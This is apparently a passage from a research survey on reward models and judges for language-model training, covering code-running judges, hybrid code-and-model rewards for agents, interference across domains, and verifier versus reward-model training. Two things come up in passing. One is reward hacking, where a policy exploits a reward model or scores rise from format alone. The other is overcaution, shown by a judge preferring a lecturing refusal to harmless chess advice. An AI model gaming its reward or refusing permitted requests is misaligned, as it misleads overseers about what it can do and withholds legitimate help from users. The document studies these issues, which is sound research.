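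Arbiter also helped choose among finished programs. A solver, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, wrote 64 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem. A random choice was right 66.2% of the time, and Arbiter's choice was right 82.6% of the time, or 84.6% when it reviewed each program eight times. A perfect judge would have reached 86.3%. The best published alternative, another judge that runs code, scored 73.7%, and a recent scalar reward model scored 68.0%. Those two figures come from an earlier study with its own pool of programs and different computing budgets, so their gaps from Arbiter's scores are approximate.

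The last section described judges that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Rewarding counterexamples seems to reduce this problem, even though Arbiter's explanations were not themselves rewarded. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of the explanations and found 83% correct. Where Arbiter had offered a counterexample, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct explanations and only 10.3% of the incorrect or empty ones. Arbiter still rejected about a third of the correct programs on the harder USACO problems.

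### What tool use costs

AgentV-RL's two checks take an average of 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds per solution, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the starting model. Zhang and colleagues measured these times on one GPU handling 128 checks at once, so a large job takes less time than the average multiplied by the number of solutions. Choosing among 128 solutions to one problem still takes over a million tokens. Using only the forward or only the backward check halves the compute, and each works fairly well alone.

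Xu and colleagues found that TIR-Judge, which can run code, was faster than the text-only reasoning judges they compared it with, because they had trained it on the shortest successful judgements and those with the fewest runs of code. A line of Python that counts letters can replace a page of counting in words. Training the 8B judge cost about $690, or $340 with example judgements from Gemini.

Arbiter writes 35,000 to 47,000 tokens per program, fewer than the same model before training. At market prices for a model this small, that output costs under half a cent. Without tools, GPT-5.5 writes about 10,000 tokens, but each review costs about 29 cents, about 65 times as much. These estimates exclude the cost of reading the input and running the tests. For a developer who needs thousands of verdicts during training, a small judge with tools may be the cheaper way to get most of a large model's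 accuracy.

### Programs, model judges and hybrids

Some policies can edit a spreadsheet or book a flight as well as answer questions, and the reward for these actions depends on what they changed. A developer can write a program to check the result, ask a language model to judge it, or give the language model the program's findings to use in its judgement.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides programmatic checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Each task has about seven checks, which read the application's files, settings or internal database, and the reward is the share that pass. The checks agreed with people's verdicts more closely than a language model judge did. Their advantage was largest where success depended on details that a screenshot does not show. For example, a document can look right on screen even if the agent never saved it.

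The programs had two advantages in this comparison. Wei and colleagues kept only tasks whose outcome a program could inspect, and they tested and corrected the programs before using them. For each application, a strong agent attempted about 15 practice tasks, and a language model and the program each judged the results. Where they disagreed and the program was wrong, the researchers' system corrected it. The finished programs are therefore accurate partly because of a model judge.

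In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that code alone did less well in messier conditions. Their system, Agent World Model, had GPT-5 generate 1,000 small simulated applications, such as shops and travel sites, each with its own database. It also wrote code for each task to compare the database before and after the agent's work. They trained agents on about half of the applications with three kinds of reward, then tested them on three outside benchmarks of tool use.

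| Reward for the 8B agent | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Language-model judge | 55.5 | 26.4 | 10.6 |
| Code checks | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| Language-model judge with the code's findings | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

*Agents' scores in per cent.*

Agents trained with the hybrid reward came first or tied for first on every benchmark, at both 4 and 14 billion parameters. Neither of the simpler rewards, the model judge and code checks, was reliably better than the other. Both made the 14B agent worse on τ²-bench, where its score fell from 36.7% to 31.0% with the model judge and 29.5% with code checks, while the hybrid raised it to 39.0%. The differences on MCP-Universe are small, and one task there is worth about 0.6 points.

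Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of code checks to flaws in their generated applications. Model reviewers found bugs in 74% to 83% of a sample of 100. If a request times out or the application fails to record a change, a rigid check may mark good work as a failure. The hybrid judge reads the agent's whole record alongside the code's findings, so it can recognise that the application was at fault. It can also award 0.1 for partial success, whereas the code-only reward is all or nothing, and this difference may account for part of the gain.

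A hybrid still has some of the unreliability of a model judge. When judges assessed the same 100 records five times, GPT-5.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on 9.2% of them and Qwen3.5, an open model, on 23.7%. Code would give each record the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong.

OpenComputer measured agreement with people, using carefully tested checks on real software, while Agent World Model measured how well agents learned, using generated checks on software with many bugs. These differences help reconcile their results. A well-tested program judges what it can inspect better than a language model does, and a language model is most useful where the program may be wrong or the task involves more than the database records.

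### Which parts of an open-ended answer can tools check?

To check the reply about an elderly father's driving, a judge could search for how often older drivers must renew a licence where the family lives, or whether doctors there have to report certain conditions. If the user had asked for fewer than 200 words, the judge could count the reply's words with code. OpenReward and TIR-Judge are evidence that judges can learn to make both kinds of check.

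How much search helps a judge depends on the sources it finds. OpenReward searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so it could wrongly confirm a licensing rule that has since changed. The judge also has to choose which claims to check and decide whether a source applies to this country and this driver.

No tool in these studies measures whether the tone would help the conversation or whether the advice suits this father. TIR-Judge's text-only counterpart was slightly better on chat, and OpenReward hardly beat a text-only judge on general preferences, so the evidence gives no reason to expect tools to help much there. Tools could help partly with omissions. A search might turn up a driving assessment that the reply doesn't mention, but the judge still has to decide whether leaving it out matters.

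Even a complete set of checks does not produce a score. One reply might be kind and well judged but give the wrong renewal age, while another is accurate but cold. A tool can establish the mistake, but how much it counts against the kindness still depends on the judge's preference data or instructions.

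## Can one reward model learn several domains without losing any?

The simplest way to build a reward model for several domains is mixed-domain training, in which developers pool the preference data and train one model on all of it. In the RM-OPD paper, Su and colleagues tried this with generative reward models of about 7 billion parameters, and the pooled model was usually less accurate in each domain than a specialist trained on that domain alone. They propose training the specialists first, then using them to train a single model. Other researchers choose among several reward models, average the models' weights, or collect far more preference data.

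### How one domain can interfere with another

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. Each domain has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the domain's loss would change if each weight increased, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. In mixed-domain training, the step combines the gradients of all the domains. Su and colleagues approximate its effect on one domain, e, as

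change in loss of e ≈ −η × [ λ(e) × |g(e)|² + sum over the other domains d of λ(d) × g(e)·g(d) ]

Here g is a domain's gradient, |g| is its length, λ is the domain's weight in the mixture and η is the step size. The first term always lowers the loss. The dot product g(e)·g(d) is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step for one domain also lowers the other's loss. It is negative when they point in opposing directions, and the step then raises the other domain's loss.

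Suppose maths and safety each have a weight of 0.5, both gradients have length 1, and their dot product is −0.5. The bracket is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so maths still improves, but only half as fast as it would without the safety term. If the safety gradient is three times as long, the dot product is −1.5 and the bracket is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the step makes maths worse.

The formula holds only for very small steps, and it misses some kinds of interference. In experiments on training policies, *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found that maths accuracy fell even though the overall gradients for maths and question answering were nearly perpendicular, and *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that training on one domain could harm another even when their gradients agreed.

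### Adding code and safety to maths

Su and colleagues looked for interference in reward models by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on maths pairs, then on maths and code, then on maths, code and safety. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and the average over four benchmarks for each domain.

| Training data | Maths, RewardBench | Code, RewardBench | Safety, RewardBench | Maths, average | Code, average | Safety, average |
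|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 86.8 | 71.9 | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Maths | 96.4 | 91.6 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| Maths and code | 94.0 | 93.4 | 68.0 | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Maths, code and safety | 92.6 | 93.8 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

On RewardBench, maths accuracy fell each time the researchers added a domain, though it stayed 6 points above the untrained model. Code accuracy improved throughout, including by 5 points from maths data alone, so training on one domain also helped another.

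The two sets of scores differ on which data hurt maths. On RewardBench, which has 447 maths pairs, the model misjudged about 11 more pairs after the researchers added code data and another 6 after they added safety data. The average maths score over four benchmarks rose slightly when they added code and fell by 3 points when they added safety.

Even that 3-point fall may not be due to interference. The maths-only model in the table averages 83.9% on maths, but the paper's maths specialist, apparently trained by the same method on the same data, averages 86.9%. This suggests that similar runs can differ by 3 points anyway. Dilution could also cause the fall, since adding domains leaves fewer maths examples in each training step.

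### Specialists that teach one student

Su and colleagues blame the practice of rewarding only the verdict as well as the conflicting gradients. Their method, RM-OPD, addresses both problems:

1. The researchers train three specialists from the same starting model, each by reinforcement learning on about 25,000 preference pairs from one domain.
2. A fresh copy of the starting model, called the student, writes eight judgements of each pair.
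3. The specialist for that pair's domain reads each judgement and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
4. Each token receives its own training signal:

signal = ln(specialist's probability) − ln(student's probability)

Suppose the student is checking a faulty factorisation and writes "correct", to which it gave a probability of 0.6. If the specialist gives "correct" a probability of only 0.2, the signal is ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1, and training makes the student less likely to write "correct" in that context. Only the specialists are trained on the preference labels.

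The three domains supplied equal numbers of prompts, but judgements of maths were much longer. Maths therefore supplied 63.3% of the tokens, code 22.0% and safety 14.8%, and without a correction it would dominate the training. To give each domain a third of the influence, the researchers multiply its signals by

weight = target share ÷ actual share

With these shares, the weights are 0.333/0.633 = 0.53 for maths, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety. In practice, the program recalculates them for each small batch.

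Without the reweighting, the average score was 3.4 points lower on code and 2.5 points lower on safety, while the maths score hardly changed. Most of the loss on code came from JudgeBench, where the score fell by 9.6 points, or only 7 of 73 pairs. The safety result is more reliable because the score fell by 6.2 points on RewardBench 2, which has 450 safety prompts.

The specialists also receive written criteria while they score the student's tokens. Under the safety criteria, for instance, refusing a harmless request is a failure. The student doesn't see these criteria and has to learn them from the specialists' scores. Using the criteria raised average accuracy by 1.7 points and made the judgements about 26% longer.

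### Does the student match its teachers?

The next table compares the student with the specialists and with a model trained on the pooled data, all built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the specialist column, each domain's result comes from the matching specialist.

| Pairs | Untrained | Specialists | Mixed-domain training | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 maths | 39.9 | 62.8 | 47.0 | 54.1 |
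| JudgeBench maths | 55.6 | 77.8 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Themis code | 67.7 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench 2 safety | 69.8 | 84.7 | 76.2 | 84.0 |
| RMB safety | 78.4 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 73.9 |
| **Average of 16 test sets** | 66.3 | 77.4 | 71.5 | 75.4 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

On average, RM-OPD recovers about two thirds of what mixed-domain training loses relative to the specialists. It recovers less than half on RewardBench 2's maths questions, where it gets 13 more right than the mixed-domain model but 16 fewer than the specialist. On RMB's safety pairs, both RM-OPD and the mixed-domain model do worse than the untrained model, although a third of their training data was about safety. RMB has over 7,000 such pairs, so this loss isn't due to chance.

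The results are better with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the starting model. The specialists average 75.1%, the mixed-domain model 72.7% and the RM-OPD student 76.1%. Su and colleagues describe the student as surpassing its teachers, but it learned from specialists that could see the written criteria, which may explain part of its lead. RM-OPD also required training three specialists before the student, while the mixed-domain model needed one training run.

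The comparison by number of domains is better evidence that the method reduces interference. With only maths data, RM-OPD beat ordinary reinforcement learning on maths by just 0.2 points, but its lead grew to 2.3 points with two domains and 4.3 with three. If scoring every token simply taught maths better, the lead should have been large with maths data alone.

One of the paper's examples shows what a student can learn from the safety specialist. A user asks for the best way of "destroying" an opponent in chess. One answer refuses and lectures about sportsmanship, and the other recommends controlling the centre and developing the pieces. The mixed-domain model preferred the refusal because it treated "destroying" as a sign of harmful intent, while RM-OPD preferred the chess advice.

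Results outside the three training domains are mixed, and they don't suggest that combining three specialists produces a reward model that works well in all other domains. On RM-Bench's chat comparisons with matching styles, RM-OPD scored 61.0%, the untrained model 59.4% and the mixed-domain model 58.1%. On creative writing, RM-OPD beat the mixed-domain model by 5.3 points at picking the best of several answers, but lost by 2.8 points at comparing two.

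The method has practical limits too. The researchers have tested it only at 7 billion parameters. The specialists must use the same tokens as the student, and their probabilities must be available, which rules out most commercial models. The student also learns a specialist's confident mistakes. Each prompt goes to only one specialist, even if it belongs to two domains. For example, a request for a program that could be used to spy on someone needs to be judged both as code and for safety.

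### Choosing a scorer for each prompt

A developer can avoid interference by keeping the specialists separate and choosing one for each prompt. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 as an agent that builds and manages a collection of scoring tools. The collection starts with one general reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. For each training prompt, the agent checks whether an existing tool is suitable. If none is, it searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a suitable reward model and writes code to run it, or writes its own checker in Python.

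Researchers can test the choice of reward model separately from training. Feng and colleagues had language models choose among 50 reward models for each of about 400 RewardBench 2 prompts, based on the prompt, the answers and descriptions of the reward models.

| Method | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Factuality | Focus | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 57.1 | 60.0 | 97.1 | 85.3 | 99.1 | 87.2 |
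| Random choice for each prompt | 40.5 | 60.0 | 89.4 | 75.5 | 90.4 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.1's choice for each prompt | 66.7 | 71.4 | 96.2 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 90.4 |
| Average score of 50 reward models | 40.5 | 48.6 | 66.4 | 48.0 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| Perfect choice for each prompt | 76.2 | 77.1 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 100.0 | 93.5 |

*Share of prompts passed, in per cent.*

GPT-5.1's choices closed about half of the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice. That is a gain of about 13 prompts, of which only about four are maths questions, judging by the percentages. Even a perfect choice would fail on nearly a quarter of the maths and instruction prompts, because none of the 50 reward models passes them.

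The pass rule is partly responsible for how poorly averaging the scores appears to work. The rule raises e to the power of each answer's score, and a prompt passes only if the good answer's value is more than half of the total. If the good answer scores 2 and the three bad ones each score 1, the good answer's share is e² / (e² + 3e), or 48%, so the prompt fails even though the good answer ranks first. Averaging many reward models can shrink the gaps between answers' scores enough to cause such failures. The reward models also have no common scale, so those with the largest scores can dominate the average.

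Feng and colleagues then trained two policies on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat. The hand-picked reward in the table uses answer checks for maths, tests for code, and learned reward models where no exact check exists.

| Source of reward | Llama GSM8K | Llama LeetCode | Llama chat | Llama average | Qwen GSM8K | Qwen LeetCode | Qwen chat | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
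| None (no training) | 60.5 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 37.8 | 32.0 | 6.3 | 71.7 | 29.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama | 11.3 | 9.0 | 60.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 71.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 72.0 | 7.2 | 71.3 | 39.9 | 92.0 | 21.5 | 78.3 | 45.9 |
| Hand-picked for each domain | 42.4 | 10.3 | 63.9 | 33.6 | 95.3 | 8.5 | 74.6 | 44.4 |
| RLAR | 73.6 | 11.7 | 67.0 | 41.7 | 93.7 | 23.3 | 74.8 | 47.2 |

*Scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B policies. The averages also include other maths, code and translation tests.*

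RLAR has the highest average for both policies, but the sizes of the gains are misleading. The Qwen policy scored zero on GSM8K after training with the Skywork model because it had stopped writing its answers in the format the test required. It may still have been solving the problems. Rewarding the right format can therefore raise a score a lot without improving the maths. Oddly, the hand-picked reward, which checks maths answers directly, lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 18 points. RLAR did not protect every domain either, as Llama's chat score fell by 2 points. GPT-5 graded the chat answers, which may favour the policies trained with GPT-5 as a judge.

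The agent used 23.7 million GPT-5 tokens and 72 GPU-hours, compared with 120 million tokens and 288 GPU-hours when GPT-5 judged every answer.

The agent's dependence on existing reward models is a more basic limit. In an analysis of more than 8,000 training prompts, learned reward models handled 96.4% of the calls, and a single Skywork model handled 52.5%. For nearly half of the prompts that involved writing essays or filling in missing passages, the agent found no specialist model and fell back on the general one. It can write a script that checks a maths problem, but not one that judges essays well. Of 118 scripts it wrote, 112 ran without errors, though a script that runs may still give the wrong score.

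### A small router also has to generalise

An agent like GPT-5 already has a lot of knowledge about each domain. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) trained a router with only 135 million parameters to choose among four small reward models. The router learned from about 50,000 preference pairs which reward model tended to be right on each kind of pair.

The router chose correctly on 90.3% of new pairs from one of its training sources, compared with 81.4% for the best single reward model. On RewardBench 2, its lead almost disappeared (87.9% against 87.7%), and on the benchmark's maths pairs it scored 86.8%, below the best single model's 90.1%. The router therefore lost most of its advantage on unfamiliar prompts, which were the problem routing was meant to solve.

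Wu and Lu keep updating the router during policy training. The router samples from its estimates of each reward model's value, so it sometimes picks reward models whose value is still uncertain. The policy's new answers have no known labels, so the updates depend on how easily the policy fits the labels a reward model supplies. A reward model that shares the policy's mistakes could score well by that measure. In a simulation with known labels, the updates raised the router's accuracy by only 0.3 points. The trained policy scored 75.7% on GSM8K, about 1 point higher than a policy trained with the best single reward model.

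Routing can also happen inside one network. *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism* (2024) describes a small reward model with several expert layers and an internal router that sends each input to a few of them. This mixture of experts keeps some weights separate, but it still trains on all the data together and shares its other layers, where domains could interfere with each other. *UMM-RM* (2025) trains a mixture of experts and then averages the experts into an ordinary network. The method is meant to reduce reward hacking, so the paper offers little evidence about accuracy across domains.

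### Merging a judge with a model that knows maths

Model merging combines separately trained networks by averaging their weights, without further training. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merged a general reward model with language models trained to solve maths problems or write code. If both models began as the same network, the result is

merged weights = starting weights + λ × (changes from maths training) + (1 − λ) × (changes from reward training)

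With λ at 0.35, the merged model keeps 35% of the weight changes from maths training and 65% of those from reward training. Merging requires no preference pairs about maths, except a small set for choosing λ.

After the merge, the reward model, built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, improved from 68.2% to 85.2% on RewardBench's maths pairs and from 78.9% to 84.1% on code. Its scores on Chat Hard and safety fell by 2.9 and 0.8 points. Both scores were already below 50%, so these small falls are little evidence of whether merging harms a model that starts out accurate in those categories.

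The authorship cues in RewardBench's maths pairs probably exaggerate the merged model's gain in maths. When the merged model chose among 16 solutions to GSM8K problems, it was right 40.5% of the time, up from 35.3%. That is still a useful gain for a method that takes almost no compute, and it fits the evidence that a judge needs some ability to solve the problem.

Lin and colleagues also merged the maths and code models into the same judge, with weights of 0.2 each. The merged judge kept the full gain on RewardBench's maths pairs and most of the gain on code. Maths and code are closely related, though, and the researchers did not try distant domains such as medicine or law. Merging also requires models with the same architecture. For policies, *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that merging separately trained experts avoided interference that made joint training unreliable.

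### Can better data improve every domain?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that a trade-off between domains is avoidable. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they trained ordinary scalar reward models on 26 million preference pairs from many domains, with no specialists, routing or merging. The table compares their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with an earlier Skywork model of the same kind and size.

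| RewardBench 2 | Earlier Skywork model | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 42.5 | 66.2 | +23.7 |
| Maths | 62.8 | 77.6 | +14.8 |
| Factuality | 69.9 | 84.6 | +14.7 |
| Safety | 93.3 | 96.7 | +3.4 |
| Focus | 96.2 | 98.4 | +2.2 |

*Accuracy in per cent; guessing gets 25.*

Every domain improved, and the weakest improved most. The gap between the best and worst domains shrank from 54 points to 32 but is still large. The new model is also much less easily misled by style. It scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, while a slightly revised version of the earlier model scored 49.3%.

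The quantity of data doesn't explain the improvement. In a test with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced a reward model no better than the team's starting model. A model trained on about 290,000 carefully selected pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The selection began with human labellers, who could use search engines and have language models run code. The team repeatedly trained a reward model, found the pairs it misjudged, and collected more pairs like them. Language models labelled these new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After eight rounds and about 1 million pairs, the team used its reward models and language models to filter the remaining pairs automatically.

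One experiment suggests that the human labels helped mostly because labellers had written guidance and tools for checking facts and code. With these aids, their labels raised the reward model's average score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points when labellers saw only the conversation and the two answers. This supports the idea that ordinary preference labels contain too little information about correctness.

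The starting model still matters. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, the Llama 3.1 model averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, but a Qwen3 model of the same size averaged only 79.3%. On instruction following, the Qwen3 model scored 49.1%, 17 points below the Llama model.

*WorldPM* (2025) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preferences from public forums and found that more data did not help every kind of judgement equally. More data and larger models steadily improved the detection of deceptive answers. Accuracy on questions with definite answers improved mainly in the larger models, and accuracy on subjective preferences showed no upward trend. Forum votes may be too inconsistent to teach subjective judgement, or the test labels may reflect the tastes of only a few people.

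Skywork's results show only that any harm from pooling the domains was smaller than the benefit of better data, so the domains may still have interfered with each other. Liu and colleagues trained scalar models on hundreds of times as many pairs as Su and colleagues used for their generative ones, so either the type of model or the amount of data could explain why every domain improved. A direct test would be to train a specialist on each domain's share of the 26 million pairs and compare it with the pooled model.

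## Does training a language model across domains need a different reward for each?

A developer who trains one chatbot on maths, code and conversation usually uses a verifier to reward maths and code and a reward model to reward conversation. A single general reward model would be enough if the chatbot learned as much from it in every domain as it does from these specialised rewards.

In the most direct test so far, a small language model trained on chat prompts with a reward model became almost as good at maths as one trained with a maths verifier, and much better at conversation. But the same starting model also improves at maths when trained on logic puzzles, which weakens the result as evidence about the reward model. Other experiments show that training on one domain can harm performance in another even when every reward is correct.

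### Prompts and rewards varied separately

Comparisons of RLVR and RLHF usually change both the prompts and the reward. One policy trains on maths problems with a verifier and the other on chat prompts with a reward model, so any difference in results could come from either. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately and kept the rest of the training recipe the same.

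They drew 5,000 prompts from each of three collections:

- competition maths problems, with a rule-based verifier that gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise
- questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, with General-Reasoner's small verifier comparing the final answer with a reference
- open-ended chat requests, which have no reference answers

On all three collections, they also trained policies with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was never given a reference answer. The only combination of collection and reward they did not run was chat with a verifier. Each policy started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without chat training, and trained for 60 steps, which took about three hours on eight GPUs.

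| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
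| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

*Scores in per cent. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a language-model judge prefers the policy's answer to one from a GPT-4 model.*

On MATH500, the chat-trained policy solved three fewer of the 500 problems than the policy trained with the maths verifier, although only 4.4% of its training prompts concerned maths or statistics. It trailed by 2.6 points on AIME, a much harder competition. That gap may be partly chance, since two runs of another configuration with different random seeds differed by 1.5 points on AIME. When Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base, the chat-trained policy scored 15.7% on AIME, against 13.5% for the verifier-trained policy.

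In code, however, policies trained with the reward model scored 4 to 6 points lower on MBPP than those trained with a verifier on the same prompts. The choice of reward model may explain the gap, because a smaller Skywork model built on Qwen3 brought the chat-trained policy to 61.4%, level with the policies trained with verifiers.

For conversational ability, both the prompts and the reward mattered. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were maths problems and 12.7 when they covered many subjects. Two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reader would care about, so the reward model adds little training signal there. Training on more checkable questions doesn't make up for the lack of a reward model. General-Reasoner's own 4-billion-parameter policy, trained with the same small verifier on 46 times as many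 prompts, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

No people judged the answers on either conversation test. The judge on both was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which might favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the policies it compared in the same order, scoring the chat-trained policy 21.9% and the one trained with the maths verifier 8.9%. The chat-trained policy also wrote longer answers, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval compared with about 435 for the verifier-trained policies. It was still well ahead on Arena-Hard after the scores were corrected for length and formatting, by 77.0% to 62.8%.

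### Mixing maths and chat

A developer would normally train on both maths and chat prompts. Yin and colleagues tried training on an equal mix of the two, and also on one after the other.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| The same with another random seed | 80.6 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 77.0 |
| Mixed, verifier for maths and reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
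| Maths with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then maths with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

*Scores in per cent.*

Yin and colleagues conclude that using the verifier for the maths half improves competition maths results a little and lowers quality somewhat on AlpacaEval. With the second seed, however, the policy that used the reward model for everything did about as well at maths as the one that used the verifier, which undermines the claim about maths.

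The scale of the rewards may also explain the lower AlpacaEval score. The verifier gives 0 or 1, while the reward model's scores vary much more widely, so the researchers divided those scores by 20. The divisor determines how strongly chat influences the policy compared with maths, and a smaller one might have preserved more of the gain in conversation.

All the mixed policies scored below the chat-only policy's 61.2% on AlpacaEval, but they trained on half as much chat. A fairer comparison is a policy trained for 30 steps on about 3,000 chat prompts alone. At 1,024 answers per step, it learned from about 30,000 chat answers, the same number as the mixed policies. It scored 46.4%, which the mixed policy with two rewards matched and those with one reward beat by 6 to 8 points. Adding maths therefore did no visible harm for a given amount of chat, although the mixed policies also took twice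 as many training steps.

The sequential policies received twice as much training as the others, which could account for the 83.2% on MATH500. On the conversation benchmarks, a further stage of maths training after chat training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2% but left the Arena-Hard score about the same. A further stage on many subjects, also with a verifier, hardly changed either score.

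### Would almost any reward have improved the maths?

Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness and sound reasoning, so a verifier adds little. Another explanation is that Qwen3-4B-Base could already solve most of these problems, and any training that led it to write complete, well-formed answers would have raised its scores.

The code results clearly show a large effect of this kind. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 32.9% on HumanEval, another programming test, while the 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5%. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at programming. After training with any of the rewards, the larger model scored between 84.8% and 90.2%. Scores varied widely early in training. The smaller model scored 7.3% on HumanEval after one pass through the maths problems with a verifier, and 81.1% after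 four more passes. Yin and colleagues attribute the low early scores mostly to the format of the answers.

For maths, they tried to rule this explanation out by classifying the errors on MATH500. Only 1.8% of the starting model's responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after training. However, they counted degenerate responses, such as endless repetition, as reasoning errors, so a policy that only learned to stop repeating itself would seem to reason better. The starting model often rambled, at least in conversation. A quarter of its Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit, compared with 1% to 3% after training.

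Given 32 attempts at each of the 90 AIME problems, the starting model solved 30, the chat-trained policy 33 and the policy trained with the maths verifier 35. Accuracy on a single attempt rose much more in relative terms, from 7.7% for the starting model to 11.7% for the chat-trained policy and 14.3% for the maths-trained one. Training mostly made the policies more reliable on problems the starting model could already solve occasionally.

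Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained the same starting model on one domain at a time and measured its accuracy on MATH500. Accuracy rose by 25.7 points after training on maths problems, by 24.2 after logic puzzles about truth-telling knights and lying knaves, and by 18.2 after a collection of other puzzles. Rising maths scores are therefore weak evidence that this model is learning any mathematics from a reward. Maths training raised logic scores by only 9.0 points, compared with 76.6 for logic training.

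Even the 24 points may overstate how much the model learned from the logic puzzles. Accuracy in these training logs started at around 40%, whereas Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same model before any training. How the test is run evidently makes a large difference, and some of the gain probably came from the model learning to answer in the expected way.

The sharpest test would be to train with a random reward, which carries no information about the answer. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper, found that some Qwen models improve even with uninformative rewards. Yin and colleagues did not run this control. If a policy trained with random rewards also reached 79% on MATH500, we could not tell from the chat result whether the reward model can recognise correct maths.

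They repeated four of the runs with a model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its MATH500 score rose from 43.6% to 46.8% after training with the maths verifier, 47.8% with the reward model on maths prompts and 47.2% with the reward model on chat prompts. With the verifier on many subjects, it fell to 42.6%. The reward model again did no worse than the verifier, but the largest gain is 21 problems out of 500, too little to show whether one reward improves maths more than another. The finding about conversation held up much better. Training with either verifier left the model's AlpacaEval score within 3 points of its initial 20.8%, while training with the reward model raised it to 29.9% when the training prompts were maths and 35.1% when they were chat.

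### What short training can hide

Sixty steps may be too few for the policy to learn to exploit the reward model. Training included no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so over-optimisation could appear in a longer run.

The results by stage of training show a possible early sign. Between the fifth and fifteenth pass through the prompts, the chat-trained policy rose from 42.4% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval but fell from 60.6% to 56.4% on MBPP. The other policies that used only the reward model each lost 2 to 3 points on MBPP. The policy trained with a verifier on many subjects also lost 3 points, while the one trained with the maths verifier held steady. The test has 399 problems, so each decline amounts to between 9 and 17 problems.

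In Feng and colleagues' RLAR experiments, training on scores from the same Skywork reward model sharply lowered both policies' results on GSM8K. Those experiments used different policies, prompts and training settings, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that this reward model can safely replace a maths verifier.

### Interference inside the policy

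When a policy trained on several domains does badly in one of them, the cause may be the reward, but it may also be interference between domains within the policy, much like the interference that occurs within a reward model. Several experiments have measured this effect in policies, and their estimates of its size differ.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference between domains. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples covering maths, science, code, chat and tool use. They then used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models, one each for maths, code, science, instruction following and tool use, and a sixth model on all five domains together. Every reward came from an automatic check.

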